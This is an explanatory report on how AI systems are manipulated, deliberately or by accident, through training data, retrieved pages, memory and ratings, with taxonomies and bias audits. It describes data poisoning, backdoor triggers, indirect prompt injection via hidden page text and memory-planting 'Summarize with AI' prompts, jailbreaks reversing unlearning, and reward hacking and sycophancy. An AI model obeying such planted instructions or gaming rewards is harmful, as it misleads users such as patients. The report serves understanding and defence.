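# How AI systems are manipulated, deliberately and by accident, through what they learn from and interact with

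## What does it mean to manipulate an AI system, and where can it be reached?

Manipulating an AI system means influencing it from outside so that its behaviour moves away from what its developers and users want. The influence can come through the data the system learned from, or through the web pages, files and messages it reads while in use. Attackers and some marketers do this on purpose, but a person who posts a joke on a forum or a hospital that keeps patchy records can have the same effect without meaning to.

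Computer security mostly uses a narrower meaning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference and excludes flaws that arise without an adversary. The wider meaning has a practical basis, because training works on the text alone, and a lie and a joke in the same words have the same effect. It is harder to apply when a user talks a chatbot out of its safety rules. The result is what the user wants but not what the developer wants, so whether the chatbot went off course depends on whose wishes count. Stealing training data or the model itself is a different kind of attack, since it takes information out of a system instead of changing what the system does.

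### How developers make a model

The core of an AI system is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, can have more than a trillion of them. The pipeline is the sequence from the world that generates data, through training and use, to the effects that become new data. An entry point is the stage of the pipeline at which an influence first reaches the system.

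The pipeline begins with somebody deciding what to record. A system that makes predictions about people needs labels, the answers it should learn to give, but the true answer is often not recorded, so a proxy label stands in for it. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the examples of arrests standing in for crime and painkiller prescriptions standing in for pain. Suresh and Guttag also describe two hypothetical engineers with seemingly the same problem. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and she improves it by adding photographs of women. The other has a system that scores job candidates and rates women too low. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes because his labels are human ratings and the fault is in the ratings. Both engineers would have said their data was biased, but the repair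 depended on where the bias entered.

Language models first learn from unlabelled text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes collections of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from sources such as Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages. Developers give extra weight to Wikipedia and books. They use software to remove menus, boilerplate and duplicates and to try to catch toxic text, though it sometimes also removes harmless writing in African American English. These steps don't check whether sentences are true, and nobody could do that at this scale. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) describes such datasets as too large to screen thoroughly before training.

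Next comes pretraining. The model starts with random parameters and repeats one exercise: given a stretch of text, predict the next token. A loss measures how wrong each prediction was, and training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the dataset small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the recorded answer and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction. In a language model, $x_i$ is the preceding text, $y_i$ is the token that followed, and $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, while 0.01 gives about 4.6. After each batch of examples, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

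The formula has no term for whether the text is true or who wrote it, so whatever came next in the dataset counts as the right answer. Averaging over a large dataset also protects less than one might expect. Suppose a phrase about an obscure subject occurs ten times in the dataset, and three times it continues with the same falsehood. The loss on those ten examples is lowest when the model gives the falsehood a probability of 0.3, no matter how many trillions of tokens cover other subjects. This arithmetic is only a rough guide because real models share parameters between subjects, and how little bad data it takes in practice has to be found by experiment.

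A pretrained model can continue text but does not yet answer questions well. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. People write some of these examples and, as van Duijn and colleagues describe, larger "teacher" models generate others to fill gaps and increase the volume.

Developers then train the model on ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to score well with the second model. A stronger AI system can supply the preferences in place of people. The number and order of these steps vary. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for this later part of training, has eight stages. Human feedback comes last and shapes the open-ended qualities that no program can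 verify, so raters have the most influence where there is no independent check on their judgments.

### What the system reads once it is in use

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after deployment, but the model still responds to everything in its prompt. The company that runs the service usually puts standing instructions before the user's question. A few worked examples in the prompt can also teach the model a task for the length of that exchange.

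Many systems also look things up. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that searches a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. The system turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers, picks the few passages that best match the question, and puts their text beside the question for the model to read. When judges compared quiz questions written with and without retrieval, they found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the other in 7.1%. A chatbot that searches the web does broadly the same with live pages, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of reaching the model.

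Agents give a model more text to read. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it run code, browse or call other software, and feeds the results back to it as text. Assistants may also keep notes from one conversation to the next, usually called memory. The model receives all of this in a single stream. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models have no separate channels for instructions and data, so a page that the model should only summarise can contain a command that the model follows. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

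Suresh and Guttag draw the pipeline as a cycle because decisions that a model influences change the conditions under which people collect the next round of data. A feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs change the data it later learns from.

### Why some influences are harder to undo

Whether interference happens during training or during use matters most when someone tries to repair the system. Interference during training changes the model's parameters, while interference during use changes only the model's input, until somebody collects the results as training data.

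If a retrieved page misleads a system, someone can remove it from the index, and the next answer will not draw on it. Lewis and colleagues presented this as an advantage of their design, since replacing the documents changes the system's knowledge without any training. A falsehood stored in the parameters cannot be deleted this way, because training spreads the effect of each example across many parameters that also serve other purposes. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) notes that once developers have compressed facts into parameters, revising those facts means retraining or rebuilding.

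Retraining a model from scratch without the offending data would solve the problem cleanly, but Diamant and colleagues estimate that the computing for a single large training run can cost up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore developed machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) judges exact unlearning, which gives a result indistinguishable from retraining, to be computationally infeasible for large language models.

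The approximate versions have a mixed record. Diamant and colleagues tested five of them on two small open models, trying to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. One method, simNPO, cut one model's score on the hazardous questions from 69% to 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. Under a battery of jailbreaks, prompts built to get past a model's restraints, the score went back up to 60%, so most of the knowledge was still there. With another method, RMU, the score was only 28% under the same jailbreaks, but the model's score on 100 harmless questions from neighbouring parts of biology fell from 100% to 26%. Removing one false sentence may well be easier than removing a branch of a science, so these figures do not carry over directly. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) also finds models suppressing knowledge they were supposed to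 lose, so that a little retraining can bring it back, and offers a method that resists this better.

An influence that is easy to remove can still be strong. *MeMo* (2026) notes that irrelevant or misleading passages substantially degrade the answers of systems that use retrieval. Something a system reads can also have a lasting effect without changing its parameters. For example, a note planted in an assistant's memory carries over into every later conversation until the user finds and deletes it.

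### Who does the influencing

*Deliberate interference* is action taken to change how an AI system behaves. In a clear recent case, companies targeted the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, most of them behind helpful-looking "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, so deliberate interference isn't always the work of criminals. Microsoft counted attempts, and how often they worked varied between assistants and over time.

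*Incidental influence* is an action taken for another purpose that changes an AI system. When Google began placing AI-written summaries above its search results in May 2024, one of them advised putting glue on pizza to keep the cheese on. 9to5Google traced the advice to a Reddit comment about ten years old. The commenter almost certainly wasn't trying to influence Google's summaries, which didn't exist at the time.

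*Structural influence* is distortion with no single author. Suresh and Guttag note that 5% of Fortune 500 CEOs were women in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that showed women in that proportion would be accurate but would still reinforce a stereotype. This is historical bias, which exists in the world before anyone collects data about it. Google changed its results to show more women. Whether that corrected a distortion or introduced one depends on what people want an image search to do, which can't be determined from the data.

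Incidental and structural influence both involve what one might call unintentional agents. Examples include the forum joker, a rater who favours the longer answer because it looks more thorough, and a police force whose arrest records are used as a measure of crime. An AI system can also be one when it writes training examples or rates answers for another model and passes on its own errors.

### One false sentence about a medicine

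One example is a chatbot for patients that searches the web before it answers. A company made it by fine-tuning a general language model on health questions. Drug D, a fictional medicine, is dangerous with alcohol, so the sentence "D is safe to take with alcohol" is false.

The false claim that drug D has no known interaction with alcohol can arise without anyone writing it. If a hospital's forms have no field for alcohol use, its records will show bad reactions to D but never connect them with alcohol, and a summary of those records will report no known interaction. Someone on a forum might also write the claim as a joke, and an online shop might write it to sell more of D. Software that collects web pages for training picks up both the forum post and the shop's page. The cleaning step removes the shop's menus but leaves the claim, which is polite and grammatical and contains nothing a toxicity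 filter would catch.

The pretraining data may contain little about D and alcohol besides the sentence, so a handful of pages could supply most of what the model learns about the combination. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts medical terms in The Pile, a dataset that many developers have used, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest.

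The company now has a larger model write sample answers for fine-tuning. If that model learned from the same forum, the sentence reappears as an example of a good answer. An attacker could also add it to the samples directly, a danger that *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* discusses. Raters then compare a reply that says a glass of wine is fine with one that advises asking a pharmacist. A rater with no medical training may well prefer the more direct first reply, and that preference can spread to replies about other drugs.

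Suppose instead that training left the correct warning in the chatbot's parameters. A patient asks about D and beer, and the chatbot searches but finds hardly any pages that discuss the two together. This is a data void, a topic on which little reliable material exists. *AI Overviews*, Google's post about errors in its search summaries, gives the example "How many rocks should I eat?" Practically no one had asked that before, and one of the only sites to address it belonged to a geology software company that had republished a piece of satire. The summary linked to that site. The joke about D could surface in the same way if the search finds nothing better.

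The shop can go further and add a line to its page telling any AI system that reads it to assure patients that D is safe. A drug database that the chatbot consults as a tool may contain a wrong entry. The patient may tell the chatbot that D is safe, having heard it from a friend. Manipulation can also work through the chatbot's memory. One prompt in Microsoft's collection asked assistants to remember a health service as a source of expertise. If a patient clicked a button on the shop's site that carried a similar prompt, the chatbot could keep giving them the shop's view of D for months.

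Then the chatbot answers, and the patient posts the answer online, where the next search or round of data collection can find it. Something close to this happened with the glue. Fortune (2024), citing The Verge, reported that Google's summary later repeated the advice and cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. A patient who posts the chatbot's answer to warn others about D would likewise put the false sentence on one more page.

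## How have researchers classified these influences, and what does each scheme leave out?

The false sentence about drug D could reach the chatbot through a hospital's forms, a joke on a forum, a hidden line on a shop's page or raters' preferences. Researchers have published dozens of schemes for classifying the ways AI systems go wrong, often for one purpose, such as helping security engineers anticipate attacks. Together, four of these schemes cover most of the routes, but none has a good place for every route.

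### Sorting by cause and timing

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies the ways an AI system could become dangerous by stage, either before or after deployment, and by cause. Three of the four causes are external. The fourth, "independently", covers changes that begin inside the system.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
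| **Before deployment** | A saboteur alters the software or supplies unsafe training data | Designers leave bugs or choose the wrong goals | Astronomers receive a complete AI in a signal from space | A system that improves itself starts to pursue its own goals |
| **After deployment** | Someone lies to the system or hacks it | The system mishears a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A system picks up bad habits from bad examples |

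Yampolskiy puts people who manipulate AI systems in the "on purpose" column. He considers AI that someone has deliberately made malevolent the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. His examples for the "environment" column are things like extraterrestrial signals and cosmic rays, although the name suggests it would include the influence of society. No column covers a police force whose arrest records distort what a model learns. The forum joker doesn't fit well either, since "by mistake" mostly means errors by the system's designers or users.

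One of Yampolskiy's few real cases shows how hard it is to separate external from internal causes. IBM's question-answering system Watson developed a habit of swearing, which he attributes to "learning from bad data" and classifies as "independently". But the data came from outside the system, and whoever wrote the swear words was presumably writing for other people. He concedes that most problems fit several categories and that he placed each where he thought it most likely to occur.

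In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) used this matrix as the starting point for a much larger project based at MIT. They collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and tried to classify each by who or what causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and when the risk occurs. About 86% of the risks were described in enough detail to classify.

| Question | Answers and their shares |
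|---|---|
| Entity | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Other" holds mixed and unclear cases. The percentages measure how the documents describe risks, not how often anything goes wrong, and a single person coded each risk. The coders also went by the wording, so the same biased hiring tool could be classified in three ways depending on how a document described it. In an early version of the scheme, an AI that someone "deliberately designed" to be biased counted as intentional, one that became biased through incomplete data counted as unintentional, and a statement that AI "may have unfair bias" counted as both. The final version puts that last case under "other".

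The coders noticed that they used Yampolskiy's "environment" label only when a risk had no actor, so they moved it to the question about actors. They then dropped it when they cut every question to three answers. This made the scheme simpler, but distortion with no single author is now either classified as "other" or attributed to the AI itself.

The documents attributed 71% of the risks of unfair discrimination to an AI system and presented 78% of them as unintentional. For attacks on AI systems, they attributed 78% of the risks to humans and presented 75% as intentional. Attributing discrimination to an AI system can leave out the people whose judgments it learned from. For example, a hiring model may rate women too low because the people who labelled its data did. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each risk to a human or an AI is a simplification.

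The question about timing has a similar problem. The documents placed 61% of discrimination risks after deployment and only 16% before it, whereas Suresh and Guttag put five of their six sources of bias before deployment. These results are compatible because the harm occurs when someone uses the model, but the influence entered earlier. Knowing when the influence entered is more useful for repairing the system.

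The forum joker does have a place in this scheme, under human, unintentional and after deployment. Only 4% of the risks fall in that category, which also includes people who rely too heavily on a chatbot's advice. The three questions don't distinguish a stranger who accidentally influences a system from a user who accidentally misuses it.

### Sorting by type of failure or attack

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert a system, and six unintended ones. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to have shared terms.

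Four of the eleven attacks take information out of a system. An attacker can recover private features of the training data (model inversion), find out whether a particular record was in it (membership inference) or copy the model (model stealing), and a malicious provider can recover a customer's training data. The other seven can change what a system does:

- *Perturbation attacks* alter an input, for example by adding noise to an X-ray so that a normal scan reads as abnormal.
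- *Adversarial examples in the physical domain* do this with objects, such as sunglasses with a pattern that stops a system from recognising the wearer's face.
- *Reprogramming* makes a system perform a task its creator did not intend. Researchers got an image classifier to count squares.
- *Poisoning* contaminates training. In an experiment on a medical dataset with 8% malicious examples, the recommended dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, changed by about 75% for half the patients.
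- *Backdoors* work only when a trigger is present. Researchers built a street-sign classifier that took stop signs for speed limits if they had a special sticker on them.
- *Supply-chain attacks* tamper with a model that other developers download.
- *Exploiting software dependencies* uses an ordinary bug in the software around the model.

Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked whether each attacker breaks the usual rules of access to a computer system, and found that in seven of the eleven cases the attacker does not. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft ran on Twitter, learned partly from its past conversations, so anyone with an account could help to corrupt it. Hostile and friendly messages arrived in the same way, so no one could have distinguished them using a log of who had permission to write to Tay.

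The six unintended failures are a mixed group. Reward hacking happens when the reward designers specified differs from the one they meant. Side effects are damage a system does on the way to its goal, as when a robot knocks over a vase while moving a box. Distributional shift means that conditions in use differ from those in training. In one test, programs that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed after researchers moved the lava slightly. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered inputs that cause a model to make mistakes, and common corruptions include fog, noise and changes in brightness. Incomplete testing means that nobody tried the system in realistic conditions.

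The six unintentional failures don't include historical or societal bias, although the definition would allow it. An unintentional failure is a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", and the accurate image search for "CEO" is at least formally correct. The team probably omitted bias because they drew mostly on literature about reinforcement learning and image recognition.

Microsoft's later work partly fills the gap. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) separates failures that are new with agents, such as impersonation, from older ones that agents make worse, such as memory poisoning. It names bias as an existing problem that becomes more important when AI systems act as agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes the first version as largely forward-looking, since it was based on interviews, threat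 modelling and early experience.

Vassilev and colleagues, whose terminology for NIST covers only deliberate attacks, describe them in more detail. They classify an attack by five things:

- *The type of system.* Predictive systems classify or forecast, while generative systems produce text, images or other content.
- *The stage of the life cycle.* An attack takes place in training or after deployment.
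- *The attacker's goal.* It can be to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. Generative systems add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting past restrictions that the system's owner has set.
- *The attacker's capabilities.* For generative systems these are control of training data, control of the model, control of resources that the system reads, and the ability to send queries. The list for predictive systems also includes control of the source code and of the data the model receives in use, as well as limits on whether the attacker can choose the labels of poisoned examples.
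- *The attacker's knowledge.* A white-box attacker knows everything about the system and a black-box attacker little or nothing, with gray-box attackers in between.

The shop that hides an instruction about drug D on its page is easy to classify. It attacks the integrity of a generative system after deployment, and it needs control of one web page but no knowledge of the model. Keeping the model's design secret therefore won't help a defender, and neither will restricting who can use the chatbot. The capabilities an attacker needs can also show where to interrupt an attack. Backdoor poisoning generally requires control of both the training data and the later input, so blocking either one stops it.

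A scheme that classifies influences by an attacker's goal and capabilities can't describe accidental ones, such as a hospital's forms having no field for alcohol use.

### Why bias and security have separate schemes

NIST addresses bias in a separate publication. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) warns that biases can cause harm "regardless of intent" and divides them into systemic, statistical and human bias. Vassilev worked on both documents. Suresh and Guttag's scheme has the opposite gap, since none of its six sources of bias is an adversary.

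There are good reasons to study security and bias separately. An attacker learns about the defences and changes tactics, so a security engineer has to ask what the attacker knows and controls. Those questions don't apply to an accident such as a missing field on a form. It is of little use against an attacker, but essential for studying bias, to know how different groups of people came to be in the data.

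A developer usually sees the bad output first and has to work out which kind of problem it is. Siva Kumar and colleagues give an example from Caffe, which hosts ready-made image recognition models. The digital fingerprint of one model did not match the one its creators had published. The researchers treat this mismatch as a sign of tampering. It may well have been, but the same mismatch would appear if the creators had updated the model without updating the published fingerprint. Another 22 models had no fingerprint to check.

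### A combined table

The following table is this report's own arrangement, with entry points as rows and deliberate, incidental and structural influence as columns. "Test" marks an experiment rather than something that happened in ordinary use.

About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image dataset, come from the United States and only 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which a model trained on it did worse at recognising some things, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from countries like India and Pakistan. Chatbots also tend to tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Slattery and colleagues list fine-tuning that encourages it among the common sources of false information from language models.

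| Entry point | Deliberate | Incidental | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Records and labels** | Malicious examples in a medical dataset change warfarin doses (test) | Police make arrests to enforce the law, and developers use the records as a measure of crime | Few CEOs are women, so an accurate image search shows few |
| **Data for training** | A street-sign classifier learns to misread stop signs with a sticker (test) | Watson learns to swear from bad data | ImageNet has few pictures from India |
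| **A single input** | Patterned sunglasses defeat face recognition (test) | Changes in brightness or contrast, as in ordinary photo editing, cause errors (test) | Fog causes errors (test) |
| **Pages, messages and memory** | "Summarize with AI" buttons tell assistants to trust a company | A joke on Reddit puts glue on Google's pizza | Hardly anyone has written seriously about eating rocks, so satire fills the gap |
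| **Ratings and other reactions to output** | Twitter users corrupt Tay | A news article about the glue mistake becomes a source for repeating it | Fine-tuning encourages chatbots to flatter users |

The attacks in the NIST terminology and the eleven intentional failures belong in the deliberate column. Suresh and Guttag cover much of the structural column, and their discussion of proxy labels such as arrests covers part of the incidental column. The four schemes give the least coverage to incidental influence from people who neither built the system nor use it, such as the Reddit commenter and the journalist who reported the glue mistake.

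Some of the placements are debatable. Fog is under structural influence only because nobody causes it, and Yampolskiy's "environment" would describe it better. Sycophancy is under structural influence because no single rater has much effect, but it could also be classed as incidental, since raters cause it while trying to pick the better answer.

### Cases that fit badly

Suppose a government funds a network of websites that publish thousands of propaganda articles a month but get almost no visitors. One investigator thinks the articles exist so that language models will learn from them, which would make the influence deliberate. Another thinks the operators want to rise in search results or impress the officials who pay them, which would make it incidental. The articles and their effect on a model are the same in either case, and the operators may have several aims at once. A researcher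 could reasonably enter the campaign in the row for training data and leave the column open until there is evidence of the campaign's purpose, such as internal documents.

Suppose an illustrator doesn't want AI companies to use her website, so she adds hidden text that tells any AI system reading the page to ignore its contents and report an error. She is deliberately trying to change how AI systems behave, and in NIST's terms her text could count as an indirect prompt injection that disrupts availability, the same category as a criminal's attack that disables a company's assistant. But many people would say that she is protecting her own work. Her case shows that "deliberate" doesn't always mean "malicious", and that a scheme built around attackers favors whoever runs the AI system. It is also unclear which row her case belongs in, because she doesn't control how her text reaches an AI system.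 It enters through pages and messages if an assistant reads the page for a user, and through the training data if a company collects the page for training.

In the third case, a chatbot replies that a glass of wine is fine with drug D, and a patient presses the thumbs-up button because the reply was friendly and clear. If the company trains on such ratings, they can do the same harm as the preferences of raters with no medical training. The influence is deliberate in the literal sense that a rating button is meant to change how the system behaves. It is better described as incidental if the question is whether the patient meant to cause the harmful change, since the patient only wanted a clearer chatbot. When a hundred thousand patients press the button for the same reason, no single rating matters much and the influence looks structural. There is no obvious number of ratings at which incidental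 influence becomes structural.

The entry points also overlap. Slattery and colleagues divide risks into those before and after deployment, but note that developers retrain and update models after release. A page an assistant reads today can therefore become training data next year. The table classifies each influence by its point of first contact with the system, which is sometimes impossible to establish afterwards.

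The scheme is still useful as a checklist. A company that has tested its chatbot against hidden instructions on web pages has covered one cell of its row, but it may not have checked what happens when the only page on a subject is a joke, or when there is no reliable page. The remedies also differ, since the company can block a page with hidden instructions, but a data void remains until somebody writes a reliable page.

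## How does an unequal society get into a model?

Structural influence starts before anyone trains a model. In 2023, US lenders turned down 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson et al., 2026) cites these figures and notes that differences remain between applicants with similar credit scores, incomes and debts. If a developer trains a model to imitate the lenders' decisions, the model will learn the gap even if nobody intends it to.

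### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag expanded their list of sources of bias from six to seven in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021). The sources follow the pipeline from the state of the world to the use of the finished system.

Historical bias affects text as well as image searches for "CEO". Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, and a program learns them from how people use those words in a large collection of text. They tend to associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. When researchers trained embeddings on text from a single decade, the embeddings reflected that decade's biases. Collecting the text more carefully wouldn't change this, because people really wrote that way.

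Representation bias means the data contains too little about some of the people the system will serve. A dataset from a smartphone app will miss many older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Even a fair sample can have this problem. If 5% of the adults in a medical study are pregnant, 1,000 records will include only about 50 pregnant patients, and the model will probably be less reliable for them.

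Measurement bias often arises when the link between a proxy label and what it stands for differs between groups. For example, developers often use a diagnosis as a proxy for having a condition. But when self-reported pain is a symptom, doctors miss or misdiagnose women's conditions more often than men's, so a model trained on diagnoses will rate some women as healthier than they are.

Developers can add more bias while building the model. Aggregation bias comes from using one model for several groups when the same input means different things in each. Researchers who studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them, and learned that some phrases that might look aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper. A model trained on Twitter as a whole would misread them. Learning bias comes from the training method. For example, developers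 may shrink a model so that it needs less computing power, and the smaller model preserves the most common patterns better than rare ones.

Evaluation bias lets such faults go unnoticed. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of images in one common test set for face analysis and 4.4% in another, so a system could have failed on all of them and still scored above 95% on the second. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something it wasn't built for. For example, some tools predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and courts have used them to help decide sentence lengths, although a high risk of future crime doesn't make the past crime more serious.

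### A proxy label worked through

A standard accuracy test can't reveal measurement bias when the fault is in the label. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients and are equally ill. Group B gets half as much care, perhaps because its members live farther from a clinic or can't take time off work. A hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in A and $1,000 on patients in B.

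| Patients in each group | Chronic conditions | Spending per patient in A | Spending per patient in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 30 | 3 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| 10 | 5 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The hospital has 40 places in a programme of extra nursing care and wants to give them to the sickest patients. It has years of billing records but no single measure of need, so it trains a model to predict spending, and the predictions turn out to be perfect. For a patient in group $g$ with $h$ conditions, the prediction is

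$$\hat{y} = k_g h, \qquad k_A = 2000, \quad k_B = 1000$$

A patient in B therefore gets the same score as a patient in A with half as many conditions. The 40 highest scores belong to the ten sickest patients in A and the 30 patients in A with three conditions. Group B gets no places, even though its ten sickest patients are sicker than 30 of the people in the programme.

Now suppose the hospital has a cruder model that receives only each patient's number of conditions and therefore can't tell the groups apart. Its best prediction is the average, $1,500 per condition, so it ranks patients purely by how many conditions they have. The 20 patients with five conditions get places, the other 20 places go by lottery to patients with three, and each group gets about 20 places in total.

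The cruder model's predictions are off by $1,000 per patient on average. If the hospital adds data that reveals the group, such as patients' addresses, the error can fall to zero, but the number of places that go to group B drops from about 20 to none. An engineer who checked only how well the model predicted spending would call this an improvement.

### The hospital algorithm

Something very similar happened in the United States, where health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can rarely examine such products, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079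 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the care programme. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The team simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients near the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

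The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs accurately. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, at the median score $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and possible discrimination within it. They conclude that an accurate prediction of costs was necessarily racially biased as a prediction of health.

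To isolate the effect of the label, the team trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
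| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but meant finding fewer of the most expensive patients. The share was still well below the simulated 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health, while a model has to predict it.

The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and costs, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a test on existing records, and the manufacturer had not yet put the new label into its product.

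A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since doctors have to diagnose a condition before it enters the records. If they missed more illness in Black patients, the real gap was larger. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings are a partial check, and they also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each level of predicted risk.

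An older example comes from hiring. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had used ten years of résumés, most of them from men, to train a tool that rated job candidates. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon removed the effect of that word and some others, but it couldn't guarantee that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and it abandoned the project.

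### Dialect and hidden stereotypes

Language models absorb attitudes from text even when nobody has chosen a label such as cost. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve models, the newest being GPT-4. The models were given social media posts in African American English or Standardized American English and asked about each writer, with no mention of race. One set paired 2,019 posts in African American English with their Standardized American English translations, so that only the dialect differed.

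The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's post was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standardized American English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standardized American English. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't explain the results.

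When Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, most of the models gave more favourable descriptions than people had in any of the comparison surveys, which went back to 1933. When dialect was the only cue, the descriptions were less favourable than any in those surveys. Hofmann and colleagues think this is because developers filter out open racism and train against it but do nothing comparable for dialect. Courts don't decide cases from a single post, so the percentages are better evidence of a hidden association than of its effect in practice. The models tested are also old now.

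### Audits of newer models

In a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US companies, employers contacted applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the design with 14 language models in place of the employers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings and answered only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The candidates in each pair differed only in name.

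GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. The later models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias and then improved. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training, and only one of the models they tested dates from before 2024.

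*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found much larger gaps in the same direction. In simple tests with an instruction to avoid bias, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet treated the candidates almost equally. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions.

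Other recent work finds disadvantages for women and minorities. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing the gender and ethnic group but keeping the same work history, education and skills. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model gave male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3% on average, while racial differences varied more between models.

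Much of the gender gap came from wording. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic", and an employer might treat these words as real information about a candidate. When Keita and colleagues gave the male and female versions of 300 résumés the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

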